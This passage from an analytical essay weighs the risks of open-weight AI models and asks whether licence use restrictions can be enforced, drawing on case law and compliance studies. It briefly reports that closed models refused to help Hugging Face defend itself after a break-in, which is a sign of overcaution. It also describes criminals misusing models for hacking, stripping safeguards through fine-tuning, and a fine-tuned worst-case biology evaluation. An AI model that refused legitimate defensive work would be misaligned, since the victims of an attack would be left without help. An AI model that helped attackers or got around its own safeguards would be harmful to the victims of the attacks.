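Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects models of this kind to transform cybercrime, and imagines criminals managing teams of hacking agents on their own machines with only occasional check-ins. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers share this worry about GLM-5.2, which cost about half as much to run as closed models of similar ability. These are forecasts. AISI's ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

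Both of Saxe's precedents involved a closed model. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations. In November it described Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude against about thirty targets. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was also carried out by closed models, which OpenAI was testing.

At least one real attack used an open-weight model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware emailed to Ukrainian officials. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence. Once on a victim's computer, LameHug used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for collecting system information and copying documents.

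The model probably added little to that attack. Any competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, and APT28 has many such programmers. The hackers also used the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, which can cut off an account, instead of downloading the weights. The case therefore provides little evidence about the special danger of private copies.

The small number of known cases like LameHug is weak evidence of how much harm open weights add. Anthropic could describe the misuse of Claude because it could see the accounts involved, but when criminals run a model on their own machines, no provider sees the prompts. Investigators could identify the model behind LameHug because the software contained its name. A criminal who uses GLM-5.3 privately to write an exploit, and then sends only the exploit, leaves no such trace. Open weights could therefore be adding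 substantial harm that goes largely unrecorded, but there would also be few recorded cases if they added hardly any.

### What defenders gain

After the break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This gain clearly belongs in D, because the commercial closed models had refused to help. Using an open model also let the company keep its attack logs on its own servers, which a hacking victim would probably prefer.

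Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated. Unlike a ransomware gang, he says, a hospital can't change its methods within a week.

Developers and security companies are finding other defensive uses. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, some of them about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). If that count is right, the model doesn't succeed only by remembering code. Cisco has released open-weight models built specifically to look for flaws.

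D should include only the benefits that defenders could not have got from a closed model. Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview private but gave selected defenders early access. Anthropic says they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, although finding a flaw prevents harm only once someone fixes it. A small company outside such a programme gains more from an open release than a large bank already in one.

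### Biology

For biological weapons, n is small, h is huge, and researchers have found Δp very hard to measure. The most direct attempt to measure it is a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in summer 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Half could use the leading language models as well as the internet, and the other half could use only the internet.

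Only 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core series of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. None of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI giving no help or more than doubling a novice's chances of success.

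The trial is somewhat reassuring because the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. But models have improved a great deal since then, and the trial did not cover people who already have some training. It also measured how much AI in general helps a novice, not how much open release adds to the help already available from closed models.

OpenAI examined that narrower question before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology. The altered version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from a few months earlier. It did slightly better than existing open-weight models on some biology tests, but did not add much to what such models could already do. OpenAI used this result to justify the release. The company was judging its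 own product, but the method is good because it tests the model that an attacker could make and compares it with what attackers already had.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives more recent but weaker evidence. The model answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail, though it refused more often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show whether they would help someone make a virus.

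These studies do not settle whether today's open-weight models add a meaningful biological risk. Anyone who thinks H is large in biology is relying mainly on h being large and on the possibility that Δp has grown with newer models.

### Sexual images

The evidence that releasing weights adds risk is strongest for the less dramatic harms, such as fake sexual images of real people. People faked sexual photographs long before AI, but a convincing fake took skill and time. With an open image model such as Stable Diffusion, a user can train a small add-on file that lets the model reproduce a particular person's face, then generate as many pictures as they like.

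Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women. Many were explicitly meant for making sexual images. Making a variant takes as few as 20 photographs of the victim, a good home computer and about 15 minutes. The download count doesn't show how many images people made or shared, but the variants depend on public weights, since nobody can train a variant of a model they can't get.

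The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, has tracked AI-generated material of this kind since 2023. That year it found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a single month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. The charity reported that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them. In 2025 it found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos, up from 13 the year before.

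The foundation's totals cover material from every kind of AI tool, so we can't tell from them how much came from open models. Closed services cause this kind of harm too. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI could restrict Grok after the public outcry, but Stability AI cannot restrict copies of Stable Diffusion on other people's computers.

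In the sum, n is large, Δp is high for people with no skill at photo editing, and D is close to zero because owning an image generator doesn't protect victims. Each image does far less harm than a pandemic would, but such images have already harmed many people, and attributing part of that harm to open weights takes much less guesswork.

### Which baseline to use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred other experts, concludes that open-weight models bring real benefits, especially to people with few resources, but that their misuse is harder to prevent and trace. Like the 2025 edition, it reaches no firm conclusion on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in computer security. It also gives no single figure for the danger that open release adds, and the threats above suggest that there isn't one.

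It also came out before GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and both Kimi models. These releases show a problem with judging each model by its marginal risk. In June, GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through an attack on AISI's simulated company. In July, Kimi K3 got just over halfway on average and completed the attack once. By November, anyone could download a model that sometimes completed an attack on a better-protected network. Each developer could say, perhaps correctly, that its model added only a modest amount to what was already online, but together the releases made a large difference within five months.

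The opposite mistake is to blame one developer for all the harm its model could ever do. If a competitor will publish an equally capable model four months later, the first release adds only about four months of harm, or a third of the yearly $7 million in the invented example above. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed ones during 2027, so most of the harm from any single release next year might happen even without that release.

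The fair comparison depends on the decision. A developer choosing terms for one model should compare it with what people can already download or will soon be able to. Supporters of use restrictions want them in model licences generally, and it makes more sense to judge a general rule by the combined effect of all the releases it would cover. This gives a larger H, but only if most developers adopt the rule. When one laboratory restricts its model and its competitors do not, the smaller H is the right one.

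## Are the restrictions legally binding?

A use restriction can reduce the harm from an open model only if people have a reason to obey it. The obvious reason is that a court could order them to stop or to pay damages. A developer who sues over a forbidden use has two main routes.

A developer could try to enforce use restrictions under copyright or contract law. Copying a protected work beyond what its licence allows infringes copyright, even if the copier never agreed to the licence. This helps the developer only if copyright covers model weights. A contract claim can succeed without copyright, but only against someone who accepted the terms and then broke them.

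Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, examine both routes under American law in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. They think most use restrictions on open weights would be hard to enforce by either route. They cite the lawyer Kate Downing, who had already questioned such terms in a 2023 essay, "AI Licensing Can't Balance Open with Responsible."

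### Who is the author of a set of weights?

US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about a computer-generated picture. In its 2023 guidance on AI-generated material, the US Copyright Office asks whether a person had "creative control" over the work and "actually formed" its expression. It compares a person writing a prompt to a client instructing an artist.

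Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to weights. A developer's staff choose the training data and method, but the training algorithm sets the billions of numbers. Nobody decides that a particular number in the third layer should be 0.1.

Weights may also fall outside American copyright because they serve a practical function, and the law excludes procedures and methods of operation. But courts protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that makes a computer do something. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software still carries a programmer's expression because a compiler merely translates the programmer's code, whereas weights are not translated from code that a person wrote.

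This seems right for a model trained on a large part of the internet. It is less certain for a small model fine-tuned on thousands of examples that one person wrote or carefully selected. Even then, the developer would have to show that the weights themselves resemble the examples closely enough to count as a copy or adaptation, and Henderson and Lemley expect that to be rare.

The developer may well own copyright in the program that runs the model. But it is usually simple, and a user can run the same weights with someone else's program.

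### Rulings on copies inside weights

European courts have recently ruled on whether a model's weights contain copies of other people's works, but not on whether the developer owns the weights.

In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its photographs. The judge found that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The judge later let Getty appeal because the point was "both novel and important", according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

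Within days of the London judgment, a Munich court decided the opposite in a case that the music collecting society GEMA brought against OpenAI. The court held that fixing a work in a model's parameters counts as reproduction, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. It took the same position on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. Neither ruling is final. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the OpenAI case is before the Munich appeal court.

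The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, may not settle the matter soon. Its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google, includes questions about training, but in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Maciej Szpunar recommends that the judges decline to answer them. An Advocate General's advice doesn't bind the court. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives his reasons: there is no evidence that Google trained its models on this publisher's articles, and training is not an "online use" of them.

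None of these rulings makes a developer the author of its weights. If a model contains other people's songs, the developer has less to license. The Munich reasoning could help a developer in one unusual case, where it deliberately trains a model to memorise a text of its own, because anyone who copied the weights would also copy that text. Henderson and Lemley considered this tactic and found it technically dubious. It would also undermine developers who are telling other courts that their models don't store works.

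### Conditions and promises

Even if a court finds copyright in the weights, the developer can't treat every broken term as infringement. American courts distinguish a condition, which limits the permission to copy, from a covenant, which is a promise the user makes in return for that permission. Copying in breach of a condition infringes copyright, while breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract.

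The leading open-source case is Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a project that wrote free software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names and other notices that the licence required. The trial court treated these requirements as mere promises. The appeal court disagreed, because the licence allowed people to copy and change the files "provided that" they met the requirements.

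RAIL's supporters can cite Jacobsen, since BigScience's licence also makes its grant subject to the other terms. But the terms in that case governed how people copied, changed and distributed the files, which copyright already controls. A ban on using a model to give medical advice governs what someone does with a copy they were allowed to make.

MDY v. Blizzard (2010) is closer to that situation. Blizzard's terms for the online game World of Warcraft forbade bots, programs that play while the user is away. The federal appeals court for the western states held that players who used a bot broke a promise but did not infringe copyright. Breaking a licence term can be infringement only if the term is connected to one of the copyright owner's rights, such as copying or distribution. The court reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by forbidding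 it in the licence.

Most of OpenRAIL's thirteen restrictions look more like the ban on bots than like a duty to credit authors. The flow-down clause is more likely to be enforceable under copyright, because it applies when someone distributes the model. If copyright covers the weights, Ana might infringe it by leaving the restrictions out when she posts her fine-tuned version. A user who obeys the flow-down clause but uses the model to give medical advice might not be infringing.

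### Does running a model count as copying?

A developer could reply that every use of a model involves copying, because the computer has to load the weights into memory. American courts have accepted this argument for software. EU law, which Szpunar quotes, gives authors control over "temporary or permanent" reproduction, with an exception for some temporary copies.

Loading the model into memory doesn't make a breach of the ban on medical advice copyright infringement, at least in the western United States. Blizzard's players also loaded the game into memory, and the court still treated the ban on bots as a promise. Loading would matter more if the user had no licence, because the copy in memory would then be unauthorised whatever the user did with it.

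People who use a model through a website or an API don't copy the weights, so copyright in the weights gives the developer no direct claim against them. Corvo's customers are bound only by Corvo's own terms of service.

### Contracts and later recipients

A contract can cover conduct that has nothing to do with copying, so it suits a use restriction better than a copyright license does. Contracts are also easy to form online, because most American courts require only that a website give users reasonable notice of its terms. The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion go further by making users click to agree. Henderson and Lemley accept that any developer could meet the notice standard.

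Henderson and Lemley object that weights don't stay on the official page. People regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and they found a page offering Stable Diffusion that displayed no terms. Someone who gets a model this way may never have agreed to anything with its developer, and as they put it, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't."

The flow-down clause is meant to solve this by requiring each distributor to bind the next recipient to the restrictions. If it works perfectly, Ana has a contract with the laboratory, Ben has one with Ana, and Corvo has one with Ben, but the laboratory still has no contract with Corvo. It could ask a court to let it enforce Ben's contract with Corvo as the party the restrictions were meant to benefit, but the outcome would depend on the contract's wording and local law. If Ana leaves the restrictions out, Ben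 never agrees to them and has no obligation to pass them on. The laboratory can sue Ana for the omission, but Ana isn't the one giving medical advice.

Courts have occasionally allowed terms attached to a particular object or piece of software to bind whoever acquires it. Henderson and Lemley say courts generally dislike such restrictions on things the claimant doesn't own. If there are no property rights in the weights, the terms might not bind people who later acquire them.

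### When copyright law overrides a contract

In the United States, even a clear agreement may be unenforceable. State law mainly governs contracts, while federal law governs copyright and overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. This override, called preemption, can apply even when copyright doesn't protect the material. Otherwise, a company could use a standard-form contract to take control of facts and methods that Congress deliberately left free for everyone.

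US appeals courts disagree about how far copyright law overrides contract terms. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the court in Chicago enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a telephone database. It reasoned that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, which binds everyone. Several other appeals courts follow this approach.

The court in New York is stricter. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics its users have transcribed, accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics. In 2022 the court dismissed the claim because Genius was in effect trying to control copying, which copyright law governs.

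Two years later William Alsup, a federal judge in California, rejected a similar claim by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, which had collected and sold public posts. Alsup objected that X would create its own "private copyright system" by imposing terms on hundreds of millions of people. He said X would also take away defences that Congress gave the public, such as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

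Most use restrictions aim to prevent harm rather than copying, which was the issue in these disputes. Henderson and Lemley therefore think use restrictions are more likely to be enforceable than terms that forbid building competing models. They imagine that a group uses ChatGPT, without logging in, to write replies for a disinformation campaign, and OpenAI sues for breach of contract. The group did copy text that OpenAI doesn't own, which favours preemption, but OpenAI can argue that it objects to the deception. Alsup accepted that state privacy laws survive preemption because they protect something other than control over copying, and a ban on impersonation might survive for the same reason. But if other courts adopt the rest of Alsup's reasoning, even these terms could be preempted.

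A license term should be closely tied to copying to count as a copyright condition, but it should have as little to do with copying as possible to escape preemption as a contract term. A ban on medical advice has little to do with copying, so the developer will probably need a contract, which it can't enforce against anyone who never agreed to it.

Other American laws are unlikely to make the restrictions enforceable. The main computer-crime statute punishes people who get into systems without permission. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that someone with lawful access doesn't violate it merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley conclude that a person who strips the filter from a downloaded image model, then makes sexual images of someone without consent, doesn't violate it either. A separate law forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright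 Office's position is that getting around a model's safeguards, by prompting or fine-tuning, doesn't fall under this law.

### What a developer could win

Courts usually base damages for breach of contract on what the claimant lost. A laboratory that gives its model away loses no sales when Corvo's app tells someone to take ibuprofen. If the advice is wrong, the patient suffers the main loss. The laboratory's reputation may also suffer, but that harm would be hard to put a figure on. The laboratory could instead ask a court to order Corvo to stop, but American judges have discretion over such orders and generally want proof of harm that money can't repair.

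Copyright law offers stronger remedies. The owner may claim the infringer's profits, and American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, if the owner registered it in time. But a developer can't count on an injunction under copyright law either. After Jacobsen won the argument about conditions, the trial court again refused a preliminary injunction because he hadn't shown enough actual harm. The case ended in 2010 with a settlement of $100,000.

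Vague wording makes the restrictions harder to enforce. Courts often read an unclear standard term against whoever drafted it. Corvo could argue that its app explains the leaflet in the medicine box and doesn't give "medical advice". OpenRAIL's term on harmful falsehoods requires proof that the user meant to hurt someone. The duty to disclose that a machine wrote the text is much easier to apply, because a judge can check whether the app shows the notice. Henderson and Lemley expect highly specific terms to do best in court, which is a problem for developers who want one list to cover misuse nobody has thought of yet.

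### How Europe differs

European copyright also requires human creativity, and Henderson and Lemley cite legal scholarship that finds EU law a similarly poor fit for trained models. The EU has a separate right, which the United States lacks, that protects investment in databases even if they involve no creativity. Weights are unlikely to qualify because a database must consist of independent items that a user can look up separately, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

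Contracts are stronger in the EU, which has no general equivalent of American preemption. In Ryanair v PR Aviation (2015), a price-comparison site took flight data from Ryanair's website after accepting terms that forbade this commercial use. The Dutch courts found no copyright or database right in the data. The EU's Court of Justice held that the database rules therefore didn't stop Ryanair from restricting use by contract, although national law still might. By the same logic, a lack of copyright in model weights would not by itself invalidate a use restriction that someone had accepted.

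In the EU, the main obstacle for a developer is national law on standard terms. Unfair terms don't bind consumers anywhere in the EU, and German courts also review standard terms between businesses. A German judge might uphold a ban on impersonation but strike out a ban so broad or unclear that the user couldn't tell what it covered. Even if the terms were valid, someone who never accepted them would not be in breach of contract.

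### What defenders of RAIL can answer

Henderson and Lemley are predicting what courts would do, and they could be wrong. No known judgment has struck down a use restriction in a RAIL licence. A news search on 6 December 2026 found no judgment enforcing one either, though it could have missed a lower-court decision.

Defenders can also say that the critics ask too much. Muñoz Ferrandis values the ability to enforce a licence, and that only requires the terms to bind some users, such as a company that clicked "accept" on the official page. Henderson and Lemley concede that some terms may hold in that situation, especially in courts that follow the Chicago decision, and that a contract might restrict some hateful or false speech that American legislators can't ban.

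A developer could get better evidence of agreement by requiring every user to register and accept the terms before downloading, but this would not help with copies leaked to other sites. Restrictions on the accompanying source code would have a firmer basis in copyright, but users could switch to different code. A patent would suit the purpose better in one respect, because patent law controls use as well as copying, and BigScience's licence does include patent rights. However, the developer would need a valid patent that covers running the model.

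The modest reply is the strongest of these. It supports a use restriction as a tool against companies that deal directly with the developer, but not the claim that the restriction binds everyone who obtains the weights.

### Corvo and the mirror

Suppose Corvo now builds its pharmacy app on the laboratory's original model, which is under BigScience's OpenRAIL-M licence. It downloads the weights from a mirror, a site that hosts copies of other people's files. The mirror has removed the licence, and nobody at Corvo knows about the ban on medical advice. The app gives customers medical advice, and the laboratory sues in an American court.

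| | Corvo used a mirror that showed no terms | Corvo clicked "accept" on the laboratory's page |
|---|---|---|
| Contract claim | Probably fails, because Corvo agreed to nothing | Plausible, unless copyright law overrides it |
| Copyright claim, if the weights are protected | Strong, unless Corvo relies on the licence | Doubtful, because the ban is probably a promise |
| Copyright claim, if they are not protected | Fails | Fails |

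If copyright covers the weights, Corvo is worse off for having used the mirror. It has copied a protected work without permission, and its ignorance is not a defence, though it may reduce the damages. Corvo's best answer would be that OpenRAIL offers permission to everyone, including people who got the model elsewhere. But to claim that permission, Corvo would have to accept the licence, including the ban. It could then argue, as Blizzard's players could, that the ban is only a promise.

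If copyright doesn't cover the weights, which Henderson and Lemley think more likely, Corvo never needed permission to use them. It can ignore the licence even after the laboratory sends a copy and demands that it stop. The laboratory could realistically sue only the mirror's operator, and only if that person accepted the licence before removing it. A judgment against the operator wouldn't shut down the app.

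An injured customer or a health regulator could still act against Corvo, with no need of the licence.

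## Do users comply, and does anyone enforce the terms?

Premise 3 depends on how people behave as well as on what judges would decide. If its lawyers don't want to test a use restriction, a company may obey it even though no court would enforce it, and a fraudster may ignore even an enforceable one. Researchers have measured how often licence terms reach the people who build on a model, but it is much harder to observe whether those people obey them. Most of the evidence on compliance comes from a few cases that made the news.

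### How many restrictions reach the finished application

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into the programs that use them. They searched GitHub, the largest website for sharing program code, for Python files that name any of 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than 20 likes. They analysed the code to exclude programs that mention a model only in a comment, which left about 136,000 projects. They then compared the licences in each project's files with the licence of the model it used.

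Only 0.4% of the projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept AI-specific terms. Nearly all the others had a permissive licence. Projects kept copyleft terms more often, in 25.3% of cases. The researchers could compare licences for 362,424 model-project pairs and counted 35.5% as violations. In 85% of those violations, the model had an AI-specific licence and the project had a permissive one.

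The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. Jewitt and colleagues assume that an application must include the model's terms even if its own code has a different licence. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, only 3.2% of the pairs were violations. The researchers consider that figure too low because those rules deal with ordinary software and don't cover AI-specific terms.

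Their own figure may be too high. Many programs contain no weights, only an instruction to download them from Hugging Face. OpenRAIL's flow-down clause applies to people who distribute the model or offer it as a service, and a programmer who publishes such an instruction may have done neither. But anyone who runs the program gets the model without seeing its restrictions unless they look up its page, so the restrictions may not influence them even if nobody broke the licence.

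Most of these programmers could have avoided the problem. The researchers built a tool that recommends compatible licences, and it found at least one suitable type for 86.4% of the violations.

For *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) contacted developers as well as analysing licences. They traced 12,180 GitHub projects to 3,988 models and 708 datasets, and found a licence conflict in 52% of the resulting supply chains. Many of these conflicts involve a missing licence or small differences between MIT and Apache, so we can infer little about use restrictions from the 52% figure.

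The researchers reported 60 conflicts to developers, mostly in popular projects. Developers confirmed 11, denied 9 and had not answered about the other 40 when the paper appeared. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved a RAIL or Llama licence, and the developers had already fixed four of those. Some careless developers will evidently correct a mistake when told about it, though most of the reports went unanswered.

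Many users also don't understand the terms. Wang and colleagues read samples of online discussions about licences and found that people asked what the licence allowed in 21.1% of those about models, compared with 3.6% of those about ordinary software projects. Half the discussions about models were still open when the researchers collected them.

People often fail to meet even the light obligations of permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache or BSD lacked the full licence text. The paper uses "permissive washing" to mean labelling a model as permissive without including the documents that are supposed to grant those permissions. Even among models with complete documents, only 5.75% of links to applications preserved the copyright notice.

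Hugging Face's design may explain part of this. Developers there usually just tag the model's page with a licence, while GitHub users usually put the full text in a separate file. About 74% of the GitHub applications in the same audit had complete licensing documents for their own code. A hosting site could probably improve the figures for models by adding the right file automatically.

None of these studies observed how anyone used a model. A programmer can leave out the licence and build a harmless timetable app, or copy out all thirteen OpenRAIL restrictions and still use the model to harass someone.

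### Why breaches are hard to detect

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) support the licences, but accept in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* that tools for checking whether users obey the restrictions are currently "severely lacking". They report that RAIL licences covered 12.1% of the models with a licence on Hugging Face in 2025, about half the share in January 2024, although the number of RAIL-licensed models had grown. Their online licence generator had produced 308 customised licences in 14 months, so developers can write restrictions easily.

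Companies that monitor open-source licences scan code automatically, review it by hand and take reports from the public. Evidence of a GPL breach is usually in the distributed product, but evidence that someone has broken a use restriction is often in prompts and outputs on a private computer. A scan may show that a product contains StarCoder, but not that a customer uses it to write malware.

McDuff and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a public place for complaints, modelled on the forums where programmers discuss open-source licences. Such a forum could work for visible misuse, such as an advert that imitates an actor. It would be less useful against an employer who secretly uses a model to reject job applicants, since the applicants may not know a model was involved.

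Developers can also fingerprint a model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. A developer can put that prompt to a chatbot it suspects is based on its model and recognise the model, even after someone has fine-tuned it. Watermarking adds a hidden pattern to the text or images a model produces. Either method could show which model somebody used, but the developer would still have to find the user and prove they used it for a forbidden purpose. Someone who controls the weights may also be able to remove the fingerprint or watermark by further training.

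The paper also mentions that developers may try to disable a model's abilities in certain areas. If this safeguard works, it doesn't depend on anyone reading the licence.

### Llama and the Chinese military

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on one of Meta's early Llama models. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that the team had adapted the model to process intelligence and support operational decisions. The researchers planned to extend it to strategic planning and command.

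The project broke Meta's ban on military use. Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Pomfret and Pang report no further action against the researchers and write that Meta has limited means of enforcing its terms on a public model. Meta would probably have needed a Chinese court to make a Chinese military institute delete its copies.

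It is less certain that ChatBIT did harm than that it breached the terms. Reuters could not confirm how capable it was, and the paper didn't say whether the army had put it into service. The team had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean".

There were other projects like ChatBIT. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which the US government links to the PLA, wrote that they had used Llama 2 to help train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper described using Llama to process data for the police.

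Outsiders learned of these projects because the researchers published papers about them. If the researchers had kept the work secret, Meta would have had no obvious way to find out. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote that enforcing the military ban "remains a challenge" and urged governments to watch such uses more closely. By then Meta had made an exception to the ban for American national security users, but not for the PLA.

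### Cursor's missing credit

A dispute in March 2026 concerned a commercial restriction instead. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours a developer intercepted the tool's internet traffic and found Kimi's name in the model's identifier. The developer's post received 2.6 million views.

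VentureBeat questioned whether Cursor, whose value it put at $29.3 billion, had met the licence's requirement that large commercial products display the Kimi name. Cursor's Lee Robinson said the company was following the licence, according to Dataconomy, while Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the missing credit "a miss".

In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting service, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". So Cursor may not have breached the terms, depending on what the private agreement said.

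Cursor answered within hours, which suggests that a company with customers and investors takes a public accusation about licensing seriously. But this term was unusually easy to check, because an outsider only had to identify the base model and look for its name in the product. Checking compliance with a ban on surveillance would require evidence about what Cursor's customers were doing.

Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot has since tightened its commercial terms for large hosts. A developer has much more reason to sue over a breach that costs it revenue than over misuse that harms someone else.

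### Four kinds of user

The effect of a clause depends on who would otherwise do the forbidden thing.

| User | Does the clause change behaviour? | Is the act already illegal? | Who could detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding firm | Often, if its lawyers read the licence | Sometimes; some restricted uses are lawful | Employees, customers, auditors |
| Careless user | Sometimes, once someone explains the problem | It varies | Licence scanners for missing terms; customers for some misuse |
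| Criminal | Rarely | Usually | Victims, police, hosting services |
| State | Rarely | Often not under its own law | Intelligence agencies, journalists, researchers |

A firm can comply with the clause by choosing another model. Suppose an insurer wants to automate decisions about claims, and its lawyers reject an OpenRAIL model for that reason. If the insurer uses a model under Apache 2.0 instead, it has complied with the OpenRAIL licence, but its customers are no better off.

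Careless users are easier to influence in one way, since they don't set out to break the rules. A programmer at a clinic who learns that the licence bans medical advice may ask for permission or pick a different model. But the tracing studies suggest that many such programmers never see the ban, because someone earlier in the supply chain has already dropped it.

A licence clause will rarely stop someone who already risks prison, but it could matter more where criminal law has a gap. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that sharing non-consensual sexual images was illegal in the United States and Britain, but neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools for making them. A licence could have forbidden that distribution, but the developer would still have had to identify the uploaders, who often use pseudonyms.

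Governments can authorise their own armies and police to use a model in ways its licence forbids, and they can keep that use secret. A private company's terms give them little reason to stop.

### Wide compliance, little prevention

Suppose a laboratory releases a voice-cloning model whose licence forbids imitating a person without consent. Suppose also that without this clause, 10,000 users a year would imitate someone without consent despite current laws. Most would be firms copying a well-known voice for a minor advert, and a few would be criminals impersonating company directors to steal money.

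| Kind of user | Number | Harm per user | Share who stop because of the clause | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding firms | 9,000 | $100 | 95% | $855,000 |
| Careless users | 900 | $1,000 | 20% | $180,000 |
| Criminals | 98 | $200,000 | 0% | $0 |
| States | 2 | $5 million | 0% | $0 |

The clause stops 8,730 of the 10,000 users, or 87%. But it prevents only about $1 million of the $31.4 million in harm that would occur without it, or 3.3%, so r in the earlier inequality is 0.033, not 0.87. If half the firms that stop using this model switch to a permissively licensed one and copy the voices anyway, r falls to about 0.02.

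A clause that prevents $1 million of harm may still be worth having if it costs less than that. If each firm would do $10,000 of damage instead of $100, the clause would prevent about 71% of the total harm, assuming none of them switched models.

Use restrictions are therefore most likely to work against harms that come mainly from established businesses, such as unfair automated decisions or intrusive monitoring of employees. They have much less effect on fraud, extortion and military use. This supports the case for restricting the harms OpenRAIL lists, which are mostly everyday ones, more than the case based on hackers and biological weapons.

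### Grounds for refusing service

Defenders of use restrictions can reply that other companies may act on a breach without going to court, because the licence gives them a reason to. A hosting platform can close an account, an app store can remove an app, and an employer can stop a project after an engineer points to the licence.

In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, says it uses its terms this way. It says it looks for misuse of its open models, sends takedown requests to websites and businesses, and may ban users. It doesn't say how many requests it has sent or how many succeeded. It licenses some models for non-commercial use only, so some requests could be about lost revenue rather than abuse.

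Black Forest Labs' licences for its most capable open-weight models require anyone running them to use filters. This requirement is easier to check than a general ban on misuse, because anyone can send test prompts to a public service and see whether it blocks them. But outsiders can't easily test a copy on a private computer. The company also released the smallest FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, which doesn't require filters.

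Hosts and payment companies have refused service in several disputes over sexual deepfakes, reportedly for reasons other than a breach of a model's licence. OctoML, which supplied computing power to the model-sharing site Civitai, began blocking requests for sexual images after a press investigation. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* found that even the prompt "woman nude" no longer worked. Civitai told its users it was looking for another provider.

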